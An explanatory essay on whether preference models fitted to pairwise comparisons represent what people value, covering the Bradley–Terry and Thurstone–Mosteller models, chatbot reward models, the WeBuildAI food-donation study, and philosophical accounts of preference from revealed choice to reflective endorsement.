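# Whether a preference model that predicts people's answers represents what they value

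## How a preference model learns from answers

A preference model is a formula or trained system that scores options to predict which of two a person will choose. It learns from pairwise comparisons, which are questions that show two options and ask which one the person prefers. A computer works out scores that would make the person's answers likely, then extends the scoring to options the person never saw. Mathematicians applied the idea to chess players in the late 1920s, and by then psychologists were using a closely related method to measure how people judge weights and handwriting. The same few equations now appear in an algorithm that matches food donations to charities, in research on who should receive a donor kidney, and in the training of chatbots.

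These uses require more than a forecast. Someone who lets a model decide on her behalf trusts that its scores represent what she cares about, though the scores may be based only on her answers. Accurate predictions may not justify that trust, and judging whether they do requires some knowledge of how the model produces its scores.

### Options, features and weights

People are asked to compare pairs of options, rather than rate each one out of ten, mostly because comparing is easier. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find it far simpler to express a preference than to assign well-calibrated scores.

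Before a computer can use the answers, somebody has to turn each option into numbers by recording its features, the properties that the model can use. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, model choices about a self-driving car's unavoidable crash and describe each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their age, health and species. For food donations, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, drew features from the considerations that people involved in the service mentioned most often and that had reliable data. A consideration that no data source records cannot enter the score, however much people care about it.

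The simplest score is a weighted sum, or linear utility:

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x is the list of an option's features, and w is the list of weights, which determine how much each feature counts. For example, a charity might have two features, need and distance from the donor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weights are 2 and −1, then u = 2·need − distance. Charity A has need 0.8 and distance 0.5, so it scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. Charity B has need 0.4 and distance 0.1, so it scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is 0.4 lower than A.

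The weights work as an exchange rate, so an extra 0.1 of need makes up for an extra 0.2 of distance. In a plain weighted sum, that rate is constant. The same increase in need adds the same amount to a charity's score whether its need was low or high to begin with, and a long drive subtracts the same amount in either case. The rate can vary only if the designers think to add features that allow it.

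### From a score to a probability

People do not always choose the option with the higher score, so the model needs more than scores. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on the fact that one observer can judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that each option produces an impression that varies from moment to moment around a typical value, following a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the observer picks the option with the higher impression at the time. His questions were forced choices, meaning pairwise comparisons that offer no "equal", "unsure" or "neither" answer.

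The simplest version of his theory assumes that the impressions of every option scatter equally widely, and it now goes by the name of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Noothigattu and colleagues give each option's utility a variance of ½. The difference between two independent utilities then has a variance of 1, and the probability of choosing a over b is

P(a over b) = Φ(u(a) − u(b)),

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below t. For the gap of 0.4 between the two charities this gives A a probability of about 0.66.

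The more common choice today is the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It replaces the bell curve with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ):

P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

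For the charities, e^1.1 is about 3.00 and e^0.7 about 2.01, so A's probability is 3.00/5.01, or about 0.60.

The two figures, 0.60 and 0.66, look like a disagreement between the models. Most of it is a difference of scale, because the logistic curve spreads its noise more widely. Multiply both weights by 0.625 and the Thurstone–Mosteller probabilities fall nearly into line:

| Gap in score | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone–Mosteller, same weights | Thurstone–Mosteller, weights × 0.625 |
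|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Fitting does this rescaling automatically, so the fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues report. The choice between them then tends to depend on convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), for example, gives easier computation as one of its reasons for choosing Bradley–Terry.

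A weight's size is meaningful only relative to the noise, so a weight of 2 means little by itself, but the two-to-one ratio between need and distance stays the same when the scale changes. The formula also uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every charity's score leaves each probability unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. A's score of 1.1 therefore shows only how A compares with the other charities, not whether A is a good place to send the food.

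### Fitting the weights and testing them

The computer learns the weights from people's answers by searching for the weights that would have made those answers most probable.

Suppose the person picks A. Weights of 2 and −1 gave that answer a probability of 0.60. Weights of 1 and −1 would score both charities at 0.3 and give it 0.50, and weights of 1 and −2, which count distance double, would give it 0.40. One answer therefore favours the first pair of weights, though not by much. Over many answers the computer adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and looks for the highest total, or, as programmers usually write it, the lowest value of

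L(w) = −Σ log σ(w·(x_chosen − x_rejected)).

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. With weights of 2 for need and −1 for distance, the model gives A a probability of 0.60 when A exceeds B by 0.4 on both features. If the person chooses A, each weight rises in proportion to (1 − 0.60) × 0.4, or 0.16, so need counts for more and distance counts less against an option. If the person chooses B, both weights fall in proportion to 0.60 × 0.4, or 0.24, a larger change because B was the less probable answer.

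A single answer moves both weights. A is needier than B and also farther away, and the answer doesn't show which difference the person had in mind. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, but the standard Bradley–Terry fit doesn't include that background knowledge. Asking varied questions helps to separate the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights, since a few perfectly consistent answers would otherwise drive the weights up without limit.

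Thurstone assumed that his observer judged each pair enough times to yield a proportion. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a few dozen comparisons per person in total, which can be enough because features let an answer about one pair inform predictions about every other pair. Thurstone's procedure measured how consistently a person answered by repeating questions. When no question is repeated, a model has to estimate that consistency from whatever the weighted sum fails to explain, so someone who consistently follows a different rule can look just like someone who would answer the same question differently each time.

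A preference model is usually tested on questions that were not used to fit it, because it can reproduce the answers it was fitted to without having learned anything general. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, start from a language encoder that turns each option into 4,096 numbers. With that many weights to adjust, some setting will reproduce practically any pattern in forty answers. The modeller therefore fits the model on, say, thirty of the forty answers and has it predict the other ten, always choosing the option with the higher score. Agreement is the share of these held-out answers that the model predicts correctly, so eight correct predictions give 80 per cent. Interpreting that figure requires other information, such as how often the person would repeat her own answers.

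Fitting also produces weights whether or not the person decides by anything like a weighted sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), that a single number per option determines them, that only the difference between two such numbers matters, that answers are independent across pairs, and that the people answering don't differ. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction by counting free numbers. Ten options make 45 pairs, and so 45 probabilities that could vary independently, but the basic Bradley–Terry model, with one score per option, has only nine free numbers to reproduce them.

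A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. If the three questions come up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and every choice a probability of 0.50, so the person appears indifferent even though their answers follow a regular pattern. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when answers do not follow Bradley–Terry, fitting moves toward the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to them, with each pair counting according to how often it appears in the data. The model's weights therefore depend partly on which questions someone chose to ask.

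### Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers use the same likelihood on a much larger scale. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to score responses so that P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r(a) is the network's output for the prompt together with response a. Fang and colleagues present this as the ordinary model with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, and the training loss is the one given above with r in place of w·x. The network can then score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. But nobody specifies the features, so there is no short list of weights to read and dispute. The standard version also learns one score from the pooled answers of many annotators, so it may not match any one of them. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly,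 which relies on the scores far more heavily than predicting answers does.

### Predicting, weighing and valuing

Three claims about a preference model are easy to confuse: that it predicts a person's answers, that it weighs things as the person does, and that it represents what the person values. Testing the model on held-out questions directly tests the first claim, but the results are evidence for the other two only under further assumptions.

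A model can predict a person's answers well and still weigh things differently than she does. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who, when deciding which patient should get a kidney, consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. A weighted sum that counts dependents will agree with such a person when one patient has two and the other has none. It will go wrong when one has three and the other has one, because it gives them very different scores and she sees no difference. If few questions are of that kind, agreement stays high. Cousins and colleagues add that a neural network may learn the threshold without making it explicit, which improves the predictions but doesn't help anyone checking the model see that the person uses a threshold.

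A model can match how a person weighs things without matching her values. Choices also reflect habits, impulses, biases and constraints, as Wojtowicz and colleagues note. For example, a volunteer who has driven food across town for years may rate distant charities lower without thinking, but agree when asked that distance ought to count for little. A model with her exact weights reproduces this habit, so it doesn't represent her faithfully. Faithful representation requires the model to match what the person values, not only her answers. Conversely, if someone clicks through the questions carelessly, the resulting model may be right about her values and wrong about many of her answers.

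The scores can also be misread as amounts of value. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, Bradley–Terry assigns the two patients strengths (the e^u in the formula) in a ratio of nine to one. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that this does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. A choice probability measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which can be high even when little is at stake. For example, nearly everyone would take the cheaper of two identical jars of jam, even if it saved them only a penny.

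How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A shop deciding how many jars to order needs only predictions. In the food-donation system of Lee and colleagues, each person's model votes on that person's behalf, so an error about their values becomes a vote for something they do not want. In organ allocation, the way the model weighs factors also matters, because the people affected often expect an AI system to justify its decision much as a human would, and a model that chooses the right patient by weighing factors wrongly cannot provide a good justification. Chatbots are trained to score highly on the preference model, so the training target does not protect anything people value that the score leaves out.

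## The study in which participants chose between two models of themselves

Lee and colleagues asked fifteen people involved in a food charity which of two models of their preferences "best represented their thinking". One was a learned model, which a computer had fitted to the person's answers in pairwise comparisons. The other was an explicit-rule model, whose scoring rule the person had written directly. Each participant saw both models without labels. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule.

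The researchers also measured how well each model predicted new answers, and they asked participants for their reasons. Readers can therefore compare agreement with endorsement, which is a person's own judgement, after seeing a model, that it represents them.

### The charity and the people who took part

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores and school dining services to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. At the time of the study, employees called dispatchers decided manually where each donation should go. On a busy day a dispatcher had more than a hundred donations to place and often did what was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

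The charity wanted an algorithm that would save the dispatchers work and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for the volunteers. How much extra driving is worthwhile is a question of values, and the researchers asked the people it would affect.

Twenty-three participants took part: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen completed every individual session over a year. The other eight left after the first session or two because their schedules or jobs changed. There is little sign that those eight were unusually hard to predict, which would have made the results for the rest look better than they should. The linear models fitted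 to the answers of those who left predicted their held-out answers about 82 per cent of the time, close to the figure for those who stayed.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the staff of recipient organisations spoke for them. Kahng, one of the researchers, later wrote in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (2021) that including them would be valuable.

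Both models used the same eight features, which came from earlier research at the charity. In that research, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo studied what the people involved considered a fair way to allocate donations.

| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Expected minutes of driving from donor to recipient |
| Recipient size | Number of clients the organisation serves each month |
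| Food access | Whether access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood is normal, low or extremely low |
| Income level | Median household income in the neighbourhood |
| Poverty rate | Share of people in the neighbourhood below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | Weeks since the organisation last received food from the charity |
| Total donations | Number of donations it received in the past three months |
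| Donation type | Common (bread, produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared food) |

The researchers left out each recipient's address and type because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and lead participants to judge by assumption. As a result, a participant who believed that shelters should come before after-school programmes could not express that in either model.

### How each person came to have two models

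In an initial hour-long session, participants thought aloud while answering 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. In each, they chose which of two recipients should receive the donation. A web application generated the recipients at random, avoiding improbable combinations such as very high income with very high poverty. The researchers treated each answer as the participant's opinion about which choice would do more good, for instance to society, rather than which would suit the participant.

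The computer used the Thurstone–Mosteller model to fit a weighted sum to these answers. Participants who took the type of donation into account got two sets of weights, one for common donations and one for uncommon ones.

In a weighted sum, each added unit of a feature changes the score by the same amount, so a model that scores a medium-sized recipient above a small one must score a large one higher still. But several participants preferred medium-sized organisations because, Kahng explains, a donation was about one carload of food. Suppose such a participant would send a carload to a pantry with 350 clients rather than to one with 100 or one with 600. If the pantries are otherwise alike, the model will get one of those two choices wrong, whether its score rises or falls with size.

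Lee and colleagues tried adding the squares of the features, which lets a score rise and then fall. They report that this captured the shapes of people's preferences more accurately but predicted their answers slightly less well, most likely because the extra weights needed more data than a few dozen answers could supply. Neural networks and decision trees did no better, and straight lines were easier to explain, so the researchers kept the straight lines. This version agreed better with people's answers, but the researchers had reason to think it misrepresented some participants' preferences about size.

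In the second session, which also took about an hour, participants wrote their explicit-rule models. Using printed descriptions of the features, they decided how many points each should earn; the examples ranged from 0 to 30. The points could change in steps. For example, someone could give ten points to a medium-sized recipient and none to a small or large one. Participants then tested their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them in response.

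Writing a rule could change a person's mind about what should count. Thirteen participants chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons after the second session, and the computer retrained their learned models on these answers.

### The choice between Model X and Model Y

Before the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, the same 50 for everyone. The computer did not use them for fitting.

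At the session, a researcher presented the two models as "Model X" and "Model Y" and said the participant had created both. Graphs on a common scale showed how many points each model gave across the range of every feature. Over 60 to 90 minutes, the researcher explained the graphs, showed the agreement scores, and went through every comparison on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, working out on paper how each model had scored the two recipients. After the participant chose a model, the researcher revealed which was which and asked about the reasons for the choice.

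The researchers hid the labels so that participants would judge the models themselves rather than the methods that produced them, but this probably didn't fully conceal which was which. The learned models appeared on the graph as straight lines, while the written rules often went up or down in steps. A participant who remembered writing a rule with steps could have recognised it.

### Agreement and choice side by side

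Fourteen of the fifteen people who chose have scores. The other, an employee known as F1, picked the learned model but did not answer the additional questions. In the table below, D stands for donors, F for the charity's staff, R for recipient organisations and V for volunteers. Each score is the share of the 50 fresh answers that the model matched, so a difference of 0.02 is one answer. The last column gives the difference as a number of answers.

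| Participant | Learned model | Explicit-rule model | Learned model's lead, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 9 |
| D4 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 5 |
| F2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 12 |
| F3 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 3 |
| R1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| R2 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 7 |
| R3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 4 |
| R5 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1 |
| R7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| V1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 7 |
| V3 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 5 |
| V4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | −2 |
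| V5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | −12 |
| V6 | 0.68 | 0.88 | −10 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.78 | 2.4 |

The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the rule for three, and the two models tied for R7. Lee and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion about which method is more accurate. Their caution is justified, because if neither method had any advantage, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would still occur about 9 per cent of the time.

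The modest gap between the two means also doesn't show how much the result depended on the person. The rules did better than the learned models for three people, all volunteers, and the margin was large for V5 and V6. Without those three, the learned models average 0.87 and the rules 0.76.

The learned model predicted 28 of V5's 50 answers, little better than chance, but V5's own rule predicted 40 of them. Lee and colleagues noticed, informally, that the learned models had low accuracy when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently. V5's results show that a learned model can also score poorly on answers that follow a pattern. V5 may have been less consistent in the earlier answers that the model learned from, or may have judged recipients in a way that a linear model could not capture well.

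R7's tie is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show how often the two models made the same choices. Each model got 13 of the 50 answers wrong. If they got the same 13 wrong, they made identical choices on all 50 questions, but if their errors didn't overlap, they chose differently on 26.

Participants did not always choose the model that agreed with more of their answers. Five people chose their rules, but the rule was more accurate for only three, so at least two chose a rule that was no more accurate than the learned model. One of them was R2, whose learned model matched seven more answers than the rule did. At most 12 of the 14 participants chose the strictly more accurate model. This would be the figure if the other person was R7, whose models tied, and everyone else chose the model with the higher score. The totals alone are also compatible with a much lower figure.

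### The reasons people gave

All but one participant said the most important consideration was how closely the model represented their beliefs, but they meant different things by this.

Many of the ten who picked the learned model had built it last, so it reflected how they thought at the time of the choice. Others felt it weighed the features with more nuance. Some preferred its straight lines to the steps in their own rules. A rule with steps can treat two nearly identical recipients quite differently because one falls just over a threshold, and the participant who wrote it may find this arbitrary once she sees it on a graph.

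Four of the five participants who chose their rules thought the rule was better at weighing everything that mattered to them and leaving out what did not. Their learned models contained patterns they disagreed with, such as steadily more points for larger organisations. Such a pattern can arise by chance. If the larger recipient was also the needier one in several of the random pairs, the model will attribute some of the effect of need to size, even if the person ignores size. This may hardly affect the predictions, but the graph will still show size earning points, a principle the person rejects.

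R2, who directed a shelter and food pantry, had a different objection. His learned model predicted 45 of his 50 answers and his rule predicted 38, but he chose the rule. He did not trust his answers, so he did not trust a model built from them. He believed policy should come from defining principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he wanted to write a rule and accept whatever followed from it.

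On at least seven questions, R2's rule favoured a recipient he had not picked, while the learned model predicted his answer correctly. The researcher went through those questions with him before he chose between the models. He could have decided that his rule needed work, but he kept it, rightly or wrongly putting his principles above his judgements of cases. The learned model's higher agreement with his answers did not persuade him because he did not stand by the answers on which it did better. His explanation that he chose the model because of how he had made it also casts doubt on whether the disguise worked. He probably either recognised his rule or came up with that reason after the researcher told him which model it was.

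F3, one of the charity's employees, instead chose the learned model, because she thought that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The comparisons had reminded her of real decisions at work, so she had concentrated on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote her rule, she gave priority to income and poverty, and she later said she had been thinking of an ideal allocation. Although she chose the learned model, the rule appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond her operational habits.

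The learned model predicted 46 of F3's answers correctly and the rule predicted 43, so both must have been right about at least 39 of the same answers. The scores gave her little help in deciding between the two models, but the graphs showed her how their priorities differed.

V1, a volunteer, had the same two scores as R2 but arrived at them differently. In the first session, V1 used the size of the organisation inconsistently, sometimes favouring small recipients and sometimes large ones. While writing the rule, V1 decided that size should not matter, and then used the new round of comparisons to test that principle case by case. The computer retrained V1's learned model on those later answers. Both the rule and the learned model therefore came after reflection, and the learned model came after more of it. It would be a mistake to treat the learned model as a record of V1's instincts and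 the rule as V1's considered view.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people think differently when they write rules than when they compare recipients. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations. V1 said that writing rules felt "robotic", and R3 found it easier than comparing recipients because it took the emotion out of the decision. The researchers relate this to construal level theory, which holds that people who think about a problem abstractly attend to different aspects of it than people who picture it in detail. They conclude that writing rules may have encouraged idealistic beliefs, while the comparisons may have encouraged realistic ones that allowed for emotions and practical constraints.

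The interviews make this plausible, and F3's two models fit it well. But it remains a hypothesis, since no one in the study wrote a rule before making comparisons. If it is correct, the values a researcher finds depend partly on how she asks, and the accuracy test, which consisted entirely of pairwise comparisons, was not neutral between the two models. For someone like F3, a rule written with an ideal in mind had to predict answers she gave while thinking about the working day.

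### Other explanations for the ten-to-five split

Chance could have produced the result. If all fifteen participants had chosen by tossing a coin, a split of ten to five or wider would have come up about 30 per cent of the time. The study therefore provides no firm evidence that people in general would prefer a learned model to a rule of their own.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that timing also complicates the comparison. For many participants, the learned model was the newer of the two. They may have preferred it because a computer had worked it out from their choices, or because it was more up to date. The extra comparisons could also have raised its agreement score, since participants answered them closer to the time of the test. Two participants booked an additional half hour to adjust their rules, but most of the later work went into the learned models. An experiment in which half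 of the participants finished with the rule and half with the learned model could separate the effect of the method from the effect of timing.

Participants also saw the models' scores. F2, for example, chose between a model with 46 correct answers and one with 34. A person in that position has a good reason to choose the first even if she doesn't understand the graphs. Showing the scores made sense for a charity that wanted its stakeholders to make an informed decision, but it keeps the choices from being independent evidence about whether high agreement goes with faithful representation. If 12 of the 14 people did choose the more accurate model, they may have done so because it looked right to them or because they trusted the higher number. Showing some participants only the graphs would help distinguish these explanations. R2's choice at least shows that the score did not determine everyone's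 decision.

A choice between two models also doesn't show how good the better one is. Both of the models R7 chose between had mispredicted 13 of 50 answers. Some of those errors may have been unavoidable, because R7 might have answered differently on another day, but the study doesn't report how often people repeated their own answers.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method enabled participants to build models that they felt confident represented their beliefs. The evidence supports this well as a description of how participants felt. V1 started out doubting that an algorithm could be of any use in such a complicated decision and ended the third session "wholeheartedly" trusting it. But trust in the researchers may also have contributed to participants' confidence. D2, a dining service manager, considered the charity's final algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the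 researchers. Such trust could also make people more willing to accept a model of themselves, whether or not it represents their beliefs.

### How the models voted

The researchers then used the models to vote on where donations should go. For each donation, every model ranked all the possible recipients, and the researchers combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher it ranks. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one.

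All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The researchers used these averages and divided each group's share equally among its members. Because the study included only three employees, each employee's model held about 15 per cent of the vote, while each donor's held less than 2 per cent. F3's choice of her operational model over her equity-minded rule therefore mattered much more than most people's choices did.

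The final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left before they could say whether a learned model or a rule represented them better. Under the vote shares above, their models held about a fifth of the votes.

When participants saw the average model for each group, most were reassured that others also cared about need and distance. But V6 lost some trust in the charity because the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the features most important to her. She still called the algorithm fair because the group had built it together, and she was glad that a dispatcher would make the final decision from the list of recommendations.

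The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its allocations with the dispatchers'. To measure how evenly donations were spread, they used the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
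| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas, and the drives were slightly shorter. The comparison may overstate the algorithm's advantage, because the researchers applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face. They excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food on offer, but dispatchers may also face recipients that turn down a donation or volunteers who are unwilling to make the trip. Lee and colleagues named a field trial as their next step, and Kahng still listed it as the next step in 2021.

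The simulation is better evidence about the combined algorithm than about the models inside it. A program that picked eligible recipients at random, without using anyone's values, spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. Shorter drives and poorer recipients are better evidence, because participants wanted both. But nearly all of them did, so fairly crude models could together have produced much the same pattern. The researchers had also chosen the Borda rule partly because it works well with noisy estimates of what people prefer. When many models vote, some of their errors cancel out, so the group can reach a sensible decision even when some members are poorly represented.

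## Deciding what the model is supposed to represent

Judging whether a model represents one of those members poorly requires first deciding what the model should match. R2 did not trust his own answers, so a model that reproduced them was not useful to him.

The volunteer who favours nearby charities out of habit thinks distance should count for little. Suppose she also has a bad back that long drives make worse, and believes the drive across town takes forty minutes when a new road has cut it to twenty-five. Four models could each accurately represent something different about her. A model of her choices gives distance a large weight. A model of what she would choose with correct information gives it a smaller one, and a model of what she endorses on reflection gives it hardly any. A model of what is good for her gives it a large weight again, because of her back.

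### Her choices

Economists speak of revealed preferences when they infer what someone prefers from what she chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the promise of this approach, which is that an observer can learn from choices both what a person prefers and how strongly, and express the result as a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this approach a mathematical basis in the 1940s, when they proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, including transitivity, she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

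The best argument for having the model represent people's choices is that choices are observable, and whoever relies on them need not claim to know a person's mind better than she does. The economist Bernheim defends defining welfare in terms of choice because he thinks that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual difficulties. If the model is supposed to represent choices, it is enough to test whether its predictions match people's answers, provided the test questions resemble the decisions the model will make.

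Amartya Sen attacked the idea behind this target in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economic theory gives each person one preference ordering, which is supposed to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) that his argument depends on distinguishing commitment from self-interest and sympathy. A volunteer who sends food across town because the clients' hardship distresses her acts from sympathy. If she sends it because she thinks they have a claim to it, though doing so makes her no happier, she acts from commitment. Her choice puts the same weight on need in both cases, so the weight doesn't show whether the choice made her better off.

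Sen's distinction also matters for writing the questions. If respondents aren't told whether to consider the common good or their own convenience, one may answer as a citizen and another as a driver, and the preference model will fit both sets of answers in the same way.

People's mistakes are another problem. If choices define what someone prefers, then a volunteer who picks a pantry because they misread "two weeks since last donation" as "twelve" prefers that pantry. A defender of revealed preference can discard such answers, but only by appealing to some standard for what counts as a mistake.

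### What she would choose if informed and consistent

One standard is the choice she would make with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. The economist John Harsanyi, writing in the 1970s, called the preferences she would have under these conditions her true preferences, and separated them from the preferences she shows in her behaviour. This standard is attractive because it corrects her mistakes and still leaves the decision to her. The volunteer who learns about the new road, for example, still decides for herself how much fifteen minutes matter.

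Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one way to infer this target from behaviour. They treat many errors as the result of people sensibly saving time and attention, and would treat decisions as stronger evidence when a person deliberated longer. This approach needs a theory of how people save time and attention, and a wrong theory would misclassify some real preferences as errors.

The main difficulty is that nobody observes the ideally informed version of a person, and there may be more than one such version, because her reactions might depend on which facts she learns first or how vividly she learns them. Requiring her answers to be consistent doesn't settle what she prefers either. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she can become consistent by reversing any one of the three answers. The resulting orders are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each of which keeps two of her answers and ranks a different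 option first. Choosing among them requires a further judgement from her.

### What she endorses on reflection

Even a well-informed person can have desires she would rather not have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called the desire for the drug a first-order desire, and the desire about which desire to act on a second-order volition. A model of the addict's choices predicts that he will take the drug, while a model based on his second-order volition would help him refuse it.

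Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about another desire is still a desire, and doesn't gain authority merely from being about one. He distinguished desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. The player values what he judges worth doing, and sometimes that isn't what moves him. Choices show what moved a person, so on Watson's view they are indirect evidence of values, and least reliable when a person would most like help.

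In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes reflective equilibrium, a way someone might work out her values. She compares her principles with her considered judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict she revises one or the other until they fit. The volunteer might keep her principle that distance shouldn't matter and reject some of her choices, or she might consider a ninety-minute drive and decide the principle was too strict.

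The argument for representing what a person would endorse on reflection is that it leaves authority with her while allowing her to reject her own habits. It also suits a model that will act on her behalf, since she can endorse its reasons. But reflection takes time, and its conclusions can depend on where it starts and who guides it. People also flatter themselves. A principle that someone always abandons under everyday stress may describe the person she would like to be, and it isn't obvious that a model should represent that person.

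### What is good for her

Someone may endorse an arrangement that harms her because she has never been able to expect anything better. This is the best argument for making her well-being the target. The corresponding standard in medicine, best interests, is to choose the option that most promotes a patient's overall well-being.

It is hard to decide who should define well-being. If the designers do, they may build a model that predicts none of a person's answers, and then treat her disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with her. Well-being is also the wrong target for many decisions. A volunteer's bad back is a reason to excuse her from driving, but not to send the food to a wealthier neighbourhood. When a person decides on other people's behalf, a model that pursued her own good would badly misrepresent her values.

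### Preferences that form when someone asks

The targets so far assume that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering.

In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. They offered gamblers pairs of bets, in chips worth 25 cents each. One typical pair was:

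| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Each gambler first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the researchers asked.

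The inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a gambler prefers the safer bet but prices it at 7 chips and the long shot at 10, and will trade accordingly. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 10, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 7. She has lost 3 chips without playing either bet. Some participants kept following this pattern even though it left them open to such trades.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their experiments to address them. The reversals remained. Slovic reports that later experimenters did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Few surveys about values have similar conditions.

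This happens because people who set a price tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually too little, whereas people who choose attend more to the odds. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that only 10 per cent of reversals came from intransitive preferences. In the other 90 per cent, people's prices didn't match their choices, most often because they had overpriced the long shot.

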